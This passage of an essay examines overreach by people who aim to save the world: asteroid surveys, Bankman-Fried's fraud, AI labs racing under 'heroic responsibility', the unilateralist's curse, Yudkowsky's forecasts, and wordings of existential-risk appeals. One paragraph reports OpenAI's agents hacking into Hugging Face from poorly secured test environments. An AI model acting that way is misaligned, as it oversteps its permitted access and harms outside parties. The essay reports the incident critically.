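Telling Franck's group to leave the matter to their superiors would still have been a mistake. The group knew more about the weapon than almost anyone in government, and their forecast of the Soviet bomb was much better than that of the general in charge. They also asked governments to decide. If they had been wrong, the worst result would probably have been a poor treaty.

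### Astronomers and the giggle factor

Astronomers who worried about asteroids used to complain of a "giggle factor", because officials and journalists struggled not to laugh at the subject. In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed an international search for the large ones. Two years later, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some of them as big as the Earth, and a congressional committee asked NASA for a plan. In 1998 NASA undertook to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA missed it.

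The $70 million search that Thorstad discusses has found about 95 per cent of the large asteroids. None of these is on course to hit us in the next hundred years, so the remaining danger comes from the 5 per cent not yet found. If the missing ones are no more dangerous than the others, the chance of a strike falls from Thorstad's estimate of one in 6,000 per century to about one in 120,000.

The astronomers replaced a guess with a catalogue of asteroids and their orbits. Finding these asteroids saved nobody, because they were going to miss us anyway, but if one of the orbits had been dangerous, the catalogue would probably have given us decades to do something about it. Others might well have started a search after the comet hit Jupiter, particularly as electronic cameras were making searches cheaper, so the first campaigners may have brought the search forward by only a few years.

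They also proposed to search for asteroids before doing anything drastic. In the early 1990s some weapons designers wanted to develop nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids. Carl Sagan objected that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, the worry that Ord later repeated. A telescope can't do that kind of damage, and if the danger had turned out to be imaginary, the search would still have produced a map of the solar system at a modest cost to the taxpayer.

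We remember these two campaigns partly because they achieved something. Many others must have failed without doing either good or harm.

### Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money to give it away. In 2022 his foundation promised more than $100 million to projects meant to improve the long-run future, many of them concerned with existential risk. That November, FTX's customers tried to withdraw their deposits, but about $8 billion was missing. Much of it had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

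Bankman-Fried had been open about his attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. He said that, with a caveat or two, he would play, and would keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so after ten rounds it is 22 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840.

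Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted with utilitarianism. That suggests his ethics played a part in the crime. But days after FTX collapsed, a Vox reporter asked him in a private exchange whether the ethics had been mostly a front, and he said yes, though not all of it. Many people have stolen from their customers without any moral theory, and we can't know whether he would have done the same without utilitarianism.

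Suppose he did believe it. He argued that a donor should take bigger risks than someone who spends money on himself, because a second billion does nearly as much good for charity as the first but adds little to one person's comfort. This is a reasonable argument about his own money, but with other people's deposits he had to count their losses too. If a dollar matters equally to charities and depositors, a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning $1 billion for charity and a 49 per cent chance of losing $1 billion of deposits has an expected gain of $20 million. If a loss would also cost other charities $100 million in donations, because the public would no longer trust people who talk like him, the bet has an expected loss of $29 million.

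Even a strict utilitarian had good reason to refuse to use customers' deposits, as most utilitarian philosophers would say. Utilitarianism is still partly to blame if it encouraged him to work out each case for himself. A man with a fortune at stake who thinks he is saving the world is badly placed to estimate the damage he might do. A flat rule against touching deposits would have protected his customers from his mistakes.

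He became interested in doing good through animal welfare, and could have told himself the same story about that cause instead of existential risk. But a cause with larger stakes makes the story easier to believe, because almost any risk can seem small next to the future of humanity.

### Companies founded to make AI safe

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, to develop advanced AI safely. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups hoped to make the technology safer, but they also added competitors to the race to develop it.

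Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, blames some of this on an idea called heroic responsibility. It comes from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, in which Harry holds that anyone who takes on a problem is responsible for how it turns out, whatever other people do, so telling a teacher isn't enough if the teacher does nothing. Dai thinks this idea, or one like it, helped lead to several companies racing towards superintelligence without the public's consent, each thinking or claiming that it is justified because it is trying to save the world. He adds that Yudkowsky's institute planned for years to build the first such AI and make it safe, which he thinks helped to inspire DeepMind and so the companies that followed. He says he warned Yudkowsky at the time that the plan would probably backfire.

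One objector doubted that the heads of these companies feel heroic responsibility, and thought they mostly wanted power. Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference. The objector answered that people who feel responsible for a problem stay with it long after others have given up and turn down money and prestige that don't help solve it, while people who want power move to whatever cause is in fashion. Another objector noted that Yudkowsky tells his readers to keep moral rules even when the stakes are enormous, so a founder who cheats to win has misread him.

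Dai expects people to keep misreading him because the desire for status is so strong. Boards, courts and the separation of powers exist to limit the damage that biased people do, and he thinks heroic responsibility, the idea that people should get the job done regardless, will weaken those limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within five days he was back in charge and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. If Altman thought the board was obstructing the company's mission, heroic responsibility would seem to justify his fighting back. But many founders would fight to keep their companies even if they weren't trying to save anyone, so the episode is weak evidence about the idea.

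Yudkowsky has criticised his own early plans more harshly than most of his opponents have. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and seeing what it would have done. He would not let himself say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have made him feel important. He also refused to take comfort in never having written the program, since he had fully intended to. He decided he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready. As a result, he lost standing among people who wanted to build human-level AI, because they respected those who had code, or at least a company that was about to write some.

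Until then he had argued that going ahead was the wisest choice despite the risk of a basic mistake. He came to think that neither the quality of his arguments nor being more careful than his rivals would matter if the machine killed everyone. Even the best project in the world could still be fatal. He noticed that researchers were terrified of someone else finishing first, but that the possibility of killing six billion people by their own mistake didn't seem real to them.

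Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. He expected that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably arrive too late to matter. He thought it better to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. If somebody else launches it first, he wrote, "it kills you just the same." Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the place is good.

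If a careless rival really will succeed within a few years, a careful group that stops only removes itself from the race. But a founder is a poor judge of how careless his rivals are, and by entering the race he gives them a reason to hurry. Szilard urged the United States to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 there were good signs that Germany was nowhere near it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard this, but almost everyone else stayed.

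### LeCun's charge against Amodei

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has accused Amodei of arrogance. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes his reply when asked whether Amodei was a doomer or a promoter of AI hype. LeCun called Amodei a doomer who kept working on human-level AI anyway, and saw only two possible explanations. Either Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with the technology.

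LeCun left out the explanation that Legg would have given, that the technology is coming anyway and a careful company is better than a careless one. Amodei could believe this without contempt for the public, but he would have to think he is more careful than his rivals. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only he can build AI safely. He traced his feelings about the technology to his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent within three or four years. That may explain why he wants AI soon, but it isn't a reason to trust him with it.

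LeCun has since become blunter. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei deluded. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) covers the interview more fully and includes his view of how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. He thinks the agents did exactly what they had been told to do, inside poorly secured test environments, and that the incident was preventable. He also worries more about large companies using regulation to keep out small ones than about extinction, and he now has his own new AI company. He means his account of the incident to show that AI isn't dangerous, but it also supports the charge of arrogance, since a company founded to develop AI safely apparently could not build a secure test environment.

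Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, is some evidence against the superiority complex. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who trusted only himself would hardly invite inspectors in. However, Anthropic was already among the leaders, and the proposals most likely to slow it down depend on other companies or governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and anyone who thinks governments are this slow will be tempted to act without them.

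In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus is unpersuaded by Amodei's reputation as the responsible founder. He credits Amodei with opposing the mass surveillance of Americans and the use of unreliable AI to pick military targets without human involvement. But he objects that the US military still used Anthropic's AI for targeting, and that people who have to check dozens of targets an hour will miss errors. He also accuses Amodei of predicting too much too soon. In August 2023 Amodei said that human-level AI might be two or three years away, and Marcus thinks this could come true only if the term's original meaning is distorted.

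### When any one of ten can act

A founder can be sincere, careful and right nine times out of ten, and still belong to a group that does great harm. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each take a step that would in fact be harmful, such as publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. Each of them independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good, and anyone who thinks it good will go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, so the chance that someone takes the step is

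1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65 per cent

With thirty people it would be 96 per cent. The person who acts is the one who has made the most optimistic mistake, and to that person it may feel like being the only one brave enough to do what is needed.

The curse also works in reverse, because if any one of the ten can block a good step, somebody probably will. The table shows how often a step goes ahead under different rules, assuming each person also has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a good step for a harmful one.

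| Who has to agree | Harmful step goes ahead (per cent) | Good step goes ahead (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65 | almost 100 |
| Any two | 26 | almost 100 |
| Any three | 7 | almost 100 |
| A majority of six | 0.01 | 99.8 |
| All ten | almost 0 | 35 |

A person who waits until two of the others agree removes most of the danger and gives up almost nothing. In practice the gain is smaller, because people who read the same blogs and work in the same few cities tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistakes, a harmful step would go ahead 10 per cent of the time under every rule in the table, and consulting each other would be useless. An AI founder who wants a second opinion should therefore ask people outside his own circle.

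The example fits the publication of a virus better than the race to build AI. The genome only has to be published once, but the founders started their AI companies one after another, knowing about the earlier ones. Each could say that the harm would happen anyway. MacAskill and his colleagues once used this argument to excuse careers in banking, but later doubted it. The first founder to make the mistake therefore makes it easier for the others to follow.

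The astronomers could ignore the unilateralist's curse. If they were wrong about asteroids, a search would waste some money but hurt nobody, so they had no reason to wait until most of their colleagues took the idea seriously.

### Whether the ideology licenses harm

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk, thinks the ideas themselves are dangerous. In a 2021 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres argues that longtermism contains all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. Torres writes that someone who believes trillions of future lives are at stake "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone who stands in the way. Torres also reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects because longtermists had pressured them.

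Torres asks us to imagine two buttons. One saves a million people who are alive now. The other adds one in a hundred million to the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> people will one day exist. On figures Torres takes from Greaves and MacAskill, the buttons are equally good, so a longtermist would have to toss a coin. Torres finds this appalling, and also objects to Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

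A longtermist who replied to Torres complained of selective quotation. In the sentence after a passage Torres quotes, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark about priorities one to four without the words that restrict it to standard utilitarians. Torres emphasises a passage in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead says that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. The longtermist pointed out that this passage takes up a few sentences of a 198-page thesis, and that other things are not equal, because donations do much more good in poor countries. While writing the thesis, Beckstead earned about $20,000 a year and gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty.

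The reply is convincing about what these philosophers believe, but less so about what their readers might do, since a reader can remember the huge numbers and forget the qualifications. The nearest thing to an example is Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed more than a year after Torres wrote the essay. He committed fraud on a very large scale, which is serious but far less so than genocide.

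Torres's two buttons are both ways of helping people. Saying that lowering a risk is worth as much as saving a million lives doesn't imply that we may kill a million people to lower it. Someone who combines a scale-sensitive ethics with firm moral rules can accept the comparison and still refuse to kill. A strict utilitarian has no such rules and must rely on the argument that killing people nearly always turns out badly. So the ideas justify great harm only when someone also believes that ordinary moral rules stop applying when the numbers are large enough. Many views have been dangerous when combined with that belief, including some whose followers promised a perfect society within a generation.

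### Signs of overreach

These cases suggest asking, among other things, whether anyone else can stop a person who says they want to save the world. Bankman-Fried seemed to welcome oversight and told Congress that crypto needed regulation, but FTX had almost no internal controls, and nobody at the company could refuse him. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it dismissed Altman, he was soon reinstated. The outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman have promised will be a serious check if they can publish what they find or hold up a release, but a much weaker one if the companies can dismiss them.

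It also matters whether the person keeps ordinary rules about honesty, promises and other people's property. Defenders of heroic responsibility often cite people who did good by breaking rules. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and did not report it as an attack. During the Second World War, the Japanese consul Chiune Sugihara issued thousands of visas to Jewish refugees against his government's instructions. But a would-be hero who wants an exception should be asking to take a risk himself. Petrov and Sugihara risked their own careers, and they broke rules of obedience to avoid taking part in a disaster. Bankman-Fried broke a rule that protected his customers, who bore most of the risk.

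Reversible steps are a good sign too. Astronomers can switch off a telescope, and Yudkowsky could drop his plan to write an AI because he hadn't yet written it. Nobody can recall a virus genome once it is on the internet. A company that has raised billions of dollars is somewhere in between. One of Dai's critics pointed out that the heads of AI companies can't simply shut them down, and that if they changed their minds and left, somebody else would take over. A founder who plans to stop if things look dangerous should therefore write that plan into the company's legal structure before raising money.

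A less dramatic sign is whether the person will accept a small part. One critic of heroic responsibility imagines a hundred people who solve a problem by each doing 1 per cent of it. If each of them instead tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent of it remains. He also thinks that people who work this way undervalue management and maintenance, and talk themselves into bets by saying that even a 1 per cent chance of success would be worth it, when the real chance is more like one in a million.

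His opponent replied that apathy has done far more harm than zeal, but that we notice it less because nobody is blamed for what billionaires fail to do. This is probably true of the world in general, but it is a poor guide for advising the few people who already work late every night because they think everything depends on them.

None of these signs is conclusive. An impostor can publish a code of ethics, and an honest person in a real emergency may have no time to consult anyone. The signs also don't show whether the person's cause is the right one. They are most useful together and early on, while people can still withhold money or take a job elsewhere.

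### Yudkowsky's forecasts

The most direct way to check whether someone overrates their own judgement is to look at their published predictions, and people have argued at length about Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel takes the danger seriously himself, but thought newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who had made it. He listed six examples of what he considered overconfidence by Yudkowsky.

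Some of Yudkowsky's early predictions and projects had clear results. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, which would supposedly solve problems that no other language could realistically solve. The team did not build the AI, and Flare came to nothing.

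Other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have some deep insights and write an AI that improves itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's view better. Today's leading systems need enormous amounts of computing power and data. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an AI can do all the work of improving itself, so Yudkowsky's forecast about speed remains untested.

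Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and says that a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. He concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He later conceded that he had not defended this conclusion well enough and should have explained how he chose the examples. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was like a silly school essay, since few people that age start an organisation to prevent the disaster they predict.

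Garfinkel's critics answered that opening up a new subject is much harder than forecasting the weather, and that anyone who does it will get a lot wrong. They argued that most other researchers have a cleaner record only because they made no bold claims that could fail. One critic thought that for about ten years from 2004 nobody's views on AI risk deserved more attention than Yudkowsky's, but still considered him badly overconfident. Effective altruists have since moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views, and the critics consider this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Garfinkel's complaint was that people were moving towards Yudkowsky's views out of deference.

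Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate two uses of a track record. Yudkowsky took the danger from AI seriously when very few people did, which is a good reason to read his arguments and look into the problems he raises, but a much weaker reason to adopt his probabilities. A donor dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness needs to know whether the risk from AI is nearer 5 per cent or 99 per cent, so she should ask a range of people and give less weight to anyone who has often been too sure.

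His main forecast is also hard to score by the usual method of checking it against what happened. If he is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it, and if he is wrong, he can say for decades that the disaster is still coming. So he has to be judged on smaller, dated predictions, like the mistaken ones he made about nanotechnology when he was twenty. Critics can hold those mistakes against him because he published the predictions. Someone who has never done that may be better calibrated, or may only have been more careful not to leave evidence, and an outsider can't tell which.

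## Choosing the words in which the case is put

Critics could check Yudkowsky's early forecasts because he gave dates. Someone who says only that she wants to save the world gives listeners nothing to check, so they have to guess what she believes and plans to do. If she works for a charity that tries to prevent pandemics, she could describe her job in at least three other ways.

| What she says | What she claims | Likeliest charge | What she leaves out |
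|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to save the world." | The world is in danger and she may make the decisive difference | Arrogance | What the danger is and what she will do about it |
| "I want to protect trillions of future people." | Humanity could have an immense future, and people who don't exist yet count | Misplaced priority | The danger to people alive now |
| "This could kill us and our children." | The risk is serious and could come soon | Naivety | Everyone born later, and whether anyone can lower the risk |
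| "It's a safety job that somebody has to do." | The work is useful and she is willing to do it | None at first, then misplaced priority | How bad the disaster could be, and why she chose this job |

The first wording helps her least, because a listener who wants to disagree has only her to disagree with. With the second, he has to accept a disputed view in ethics before he hears that anyone is in danger. He may also call it naive, since the trillions will never exist if later centuries are as dangerous as Thorstad fears. With the third, the argument is about how likely the disaster is, which people can at least discuss with evidence.

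A fire inspector could use the fourth, and few people would call him arrogant. But someone can overclaim in the language of public safety too, for example by calling for a risk to be eliminated, which is more than any fire inspector promises. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned that essential systems are at risk if researchers can't stop AI models from going rogue. They called on the AI companies to work together to "eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe.

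### Whether to mention the distant future

In 2022 several people who work on existential risk proposed replacing the second wording with the third. Neel Nanda argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) that two claims are enough to justify most of what effective altruists do about these risks: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that a biological disaster has at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He thought newcomers were right to doubt these "really weird claims", so a speaker shouldn't also ask them to accept a controversial moral theory. Nanda works on AI safety even though he cares more about people alive now than about the distant future.

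Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, made a similar case. If AI might kill "you and everyone you know" within a few decades, he thought, it is inefficient to begin by asking people how much they value their descendants in the year 30,000. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice. To construct a disagreement, he had to imagine being able to lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, which nobody can do, and choosing between that and removing a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth a hundred million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer to remove the risk of war.

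Lifland (2022) tested this in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* by estimating the cost of saving a life through various kinds of work, counting only people alive today. The last column below replaces his risk figures with Nanda's minimums and keeps his other assumptions.

| Work | Risk Lifland assumes | Cost per life | Cost per life at Nanda's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
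| Reducing risk from AI | 10 per cent | $375 | $3,750 |
| Reducing biological risk | 3 per cent | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | – | $4,500 | $4,500 |

On Lifland's own figures, existential-risk work is more cost-effective than malaria nets, but not by enough to be confident. For biological risk, he started from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of about $104,000 per life and guessed, optimistically, that the work might be a hundred times cheaper, partly because it would also prevent smaller pandemics. One commenter added that if tens of billions of dollars go into these risks over the next few decades, an extra donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion did. At Nanda's minimums, AI work is only slightly better than nets and biological work is much worse. Nanda's two claims may justify taking the risks seriously, but they don't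 show that someone who counts only present people should prioritise them.

In the comments, Alexander objected that ordinary people don't decide by such calculations. If you ask them whether they would rather stop everyone they love from dying or give chickens bigger cages, their answer won't depend on cost per life. He also said his own view rests on the intuition that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that it felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent" to tell potential recruits that the conclusion is the same whether or not they care about future people. He thought the pitch would be less dishonest if it mentioned Alexander's intuition, which the original post had left out.

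Whether the omission misleads people depends on the speaker's reasons. Nanda can honestly leave out future generations because they aren't his main reason for prioritising existential risk. A speaker could ask herself whether she would still do the work if she knew humanity would die out in two hundred years anyway. If she wouldn't, people deciding whether to join her ought to know that. Lifland suggests introducing the risk first and then saying that humanity's possible long future is part of the reason to prioritise it. Someone about to change careers needs to hear the second part too, though a stranger at a party may not.

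In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill gave a practical reason for mentioning it. He thinks people should promote their goals rather than whatever currently serves those goals. If a campaigner who cares about animals tells people to eat less meat for their health, they may switch from beef to chicken, which kills more animals because chickens are smaller. Similarly, someone who worries about AI only for her own sake may decide that a small chance of dying is worth accepting for a technology that might cure ageing, and want it sooner. Another commenter pointed out that supporters who count only present lives may see little value in shelters that would let a few survivors rebuild.

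### Modest words and large aims

People who describe their work modestly may also start to aim low. MacAskill has said that people are systematically not ambitious enough, and that their ambition should match the scale of the problems they face. A careers adviser who held about 500 advising calls in a year argued in a forum essay that altruistic people too often settle into comfortable routines, while many of the most driven people devote their lives to gaining wealth or power, or to perfecting sushi. He admires how hard Jensen Huang and Lyndon Johnson worked, though he doesn't recommend Huang's shouting or Johnson's deceit. C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, it should find us "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching and reading. The adviser accepts this for most people, but not for those whose work could affect how AI turns out.

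One reader agreed with much of the advice but was uneasy about the examples. They thought a lack of trust and coordination limits progress on the largest problems more than a lack of individual effort does, and that good judgement is scarcer than ambition. They worried that a talented student might remember Johnson's ruthlessness and forget the caveats. The adviser largely agreed about judgement and cooperation. Another reader thought some very ambitious altruists had already done harm, and gave early employees of the leading AI companies as an example.

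People can describe an ambitious aim in plain words. A woman who wants every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders for dangerous viruses is very ambitious. If she says exactly that, her listener can ask how many companies do it now and how she means to persuade the rest. He will also be able to tell later whether she succeeded, which he couldn't if she had only promised to save the world.

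### The sentence of 2023

A public statement needs wording that hundreds of people will sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 22-word statement that Rethink Priorities later asked Americans about. Its signers said that reducing the risk of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", alongside tackling pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another eminent computer scientist, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

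The signers claimed that reducing existential risk is one priority among others, which is the mildest of the claims that people confuse when they argue about the subject. They gave no probability or date, and did not mention future generations. They also didn't say who should act, so governments, companies and the signers themselves could all agree that something is a global priority and each wait for the others to act.

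The sentence compares priorities rather than probabilities, so a person could sign it while thinking that AI is much less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, as long as they thought both deserved attention. But the headline of the press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

The centre deliberately kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. Few readers could call the statement itself arrogant, so sceptics turned to the people who had signed it. The Los Angeles Times asked, later in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the warning was a marketing ploy.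 The signers who run AI companies could not use the statement to answer this, because it didn't say what they themselves would do.

### The letter of 2026

Three years later, employees of AI companies were more specific about who should act. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared on 28 July 2026. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

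The signers claimed very little power. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They also said that they couldn't solve the problem and asked an elected government to help, which is almost the opposite of heroic responsibility. They did claim special knowledge, as people who see the technology from the inside. But they are also building it, and a critic could fairly ask why they don't stop. Five weeks later, the lawmakers behind the three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate among themselves. Each group was asking someone else to go first, though both may have been right that they couldn't manage alone.

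Some signers gave their reasons in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch list with 70 public comments. One person mentioned wanting their own children to have a full life, and another wrote about what we owe future generations. Nobody mentioned trillions of people or offered to save the world. Many wrote about competition between companies and the need for more time. Teddy Lee of Anthropic used the language of public safety, writing only that "Seat belts and speed limits save lives".

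Soares thought the letter was too soft. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers this worried about a bridge wouldn't begin by praising the commute. His range leaves out the experts who put the risk near zero. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects that the public will think of models hacking into other companies, while many signers have in mind machines that could replace humanity. He would have preferred to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

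Mowshowitz liked that version better but defended the published one. He thinks many people would not have signed if it had used the word "stop", and that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise. By the next day the number of signers had risen to 1,224. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

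We learn less from each signature as a result. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who also signed, thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban. They agree that somebody should develop a way to slow down, but not on when to use it. So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, and much weaker evidence about how likely they think extinction is. Anyone who cites it as a thousand experts warning of the end of the world is attributing to the signers a claim they avoided.

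### Tests of the wording

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill describes tests by Rethink Priorities of which wordings persuade people. One of the three most successful messages said that the pandemic had shown why we must prepare for other risks to humanity's long-term future. Another said that any given threat may be unlikely in a given year, but that our children or grandchildren are uncomfortably likely to face one. The third was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and their children. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

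MacAskill took this to mean that longtermism and existential risk are about equally appealing. Another commenter pointed out that two of the three messages are mainly about risk, and said they couldn't find the study. MacAskill gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the differences were large or even reliable. The tests are also from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

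Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are much better documented, but they tested whether one worry about AI crowds out another. Neither set of tests, as described, compares the four wordings or measures whether the speaker seems arrogant. Schubert's reminder that extinction would end a long future changed how bad people thought extinction was, but he didn't test whether it made them more willing to help.

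A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show each participant the same person with the same job, vary only how she describes the job, and ask whether she seems arrogant, whether the risk is real and whether the work deserves money. They should measure the three judgements separately, because a wording could make her more likeable while making the danger seem trivial.

### A pitch rewritten

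In this invented example, a student has been offered a job helping companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. She tells a friend:

> I'm going to save the world. Sooner or later somebody will make a virus that kills everyone, and hardly anyone is trying to stop it. Trillions of lives depend on what we do now, so nothing you could do with your career matters as much.

Her first sentence describes a hope, and she could describe the job instead. The second is much too confident. Nanda's estimate of at least 0.1 per cent for a biological extinction is a personal one from 2022, in a field that he says isn't his own. Lifland takes a figure of 3 per cent for this century from Ord. Nanda also notes that killing literally everyone is hard, since some people live on remote farms or serve in submarines, and that the case is much stronger for a disaster that kills most people. She can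 say with confidence that an engineered virus could be far worse than Covid-19, which had killed about 15 million people by the time Nanda wrote.

She probably hasn't counted how many people work on the problem. She could mention a specific gap instead, such as Nanda's point that not every DNA company would refuse an order for smallpox, but she should first check whether that is still true. The trillions of lives may well be among her reasons, and she can say so without treating them as a fact her friend must accept. She should drop the last claim, because she has no evidence about what her friend could achieve in another career, and he is likely to hear it as a judgement on his own choices.

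> I'm going to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, because I've found some that still don't do it properly. Covid killed about 15 million people in two years, and a virus that somebody designed could be much worse. I don't know whether one could kill everyone. The guesses I've seen for this century run from one in a thousand to about one in thirty, and nobody can really check them. That's enough for me, partly because I also care about the people who would never get to live, but you don't have to agree with that to want the orders checked. I may be bad at it, so I'll ask the people I work with after a year, and if I am, I'll do something else.

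This version is less stirring and about three times as long. In a short conversation she might say only the first sentence. Her friend can still answer that a nurse would save more people, and she would then have to compare the two jobs. She should also change the words to fit her actual reasons, for example by replacing "partly" with "mainly" if she would never have considered the job without the argument about future people.
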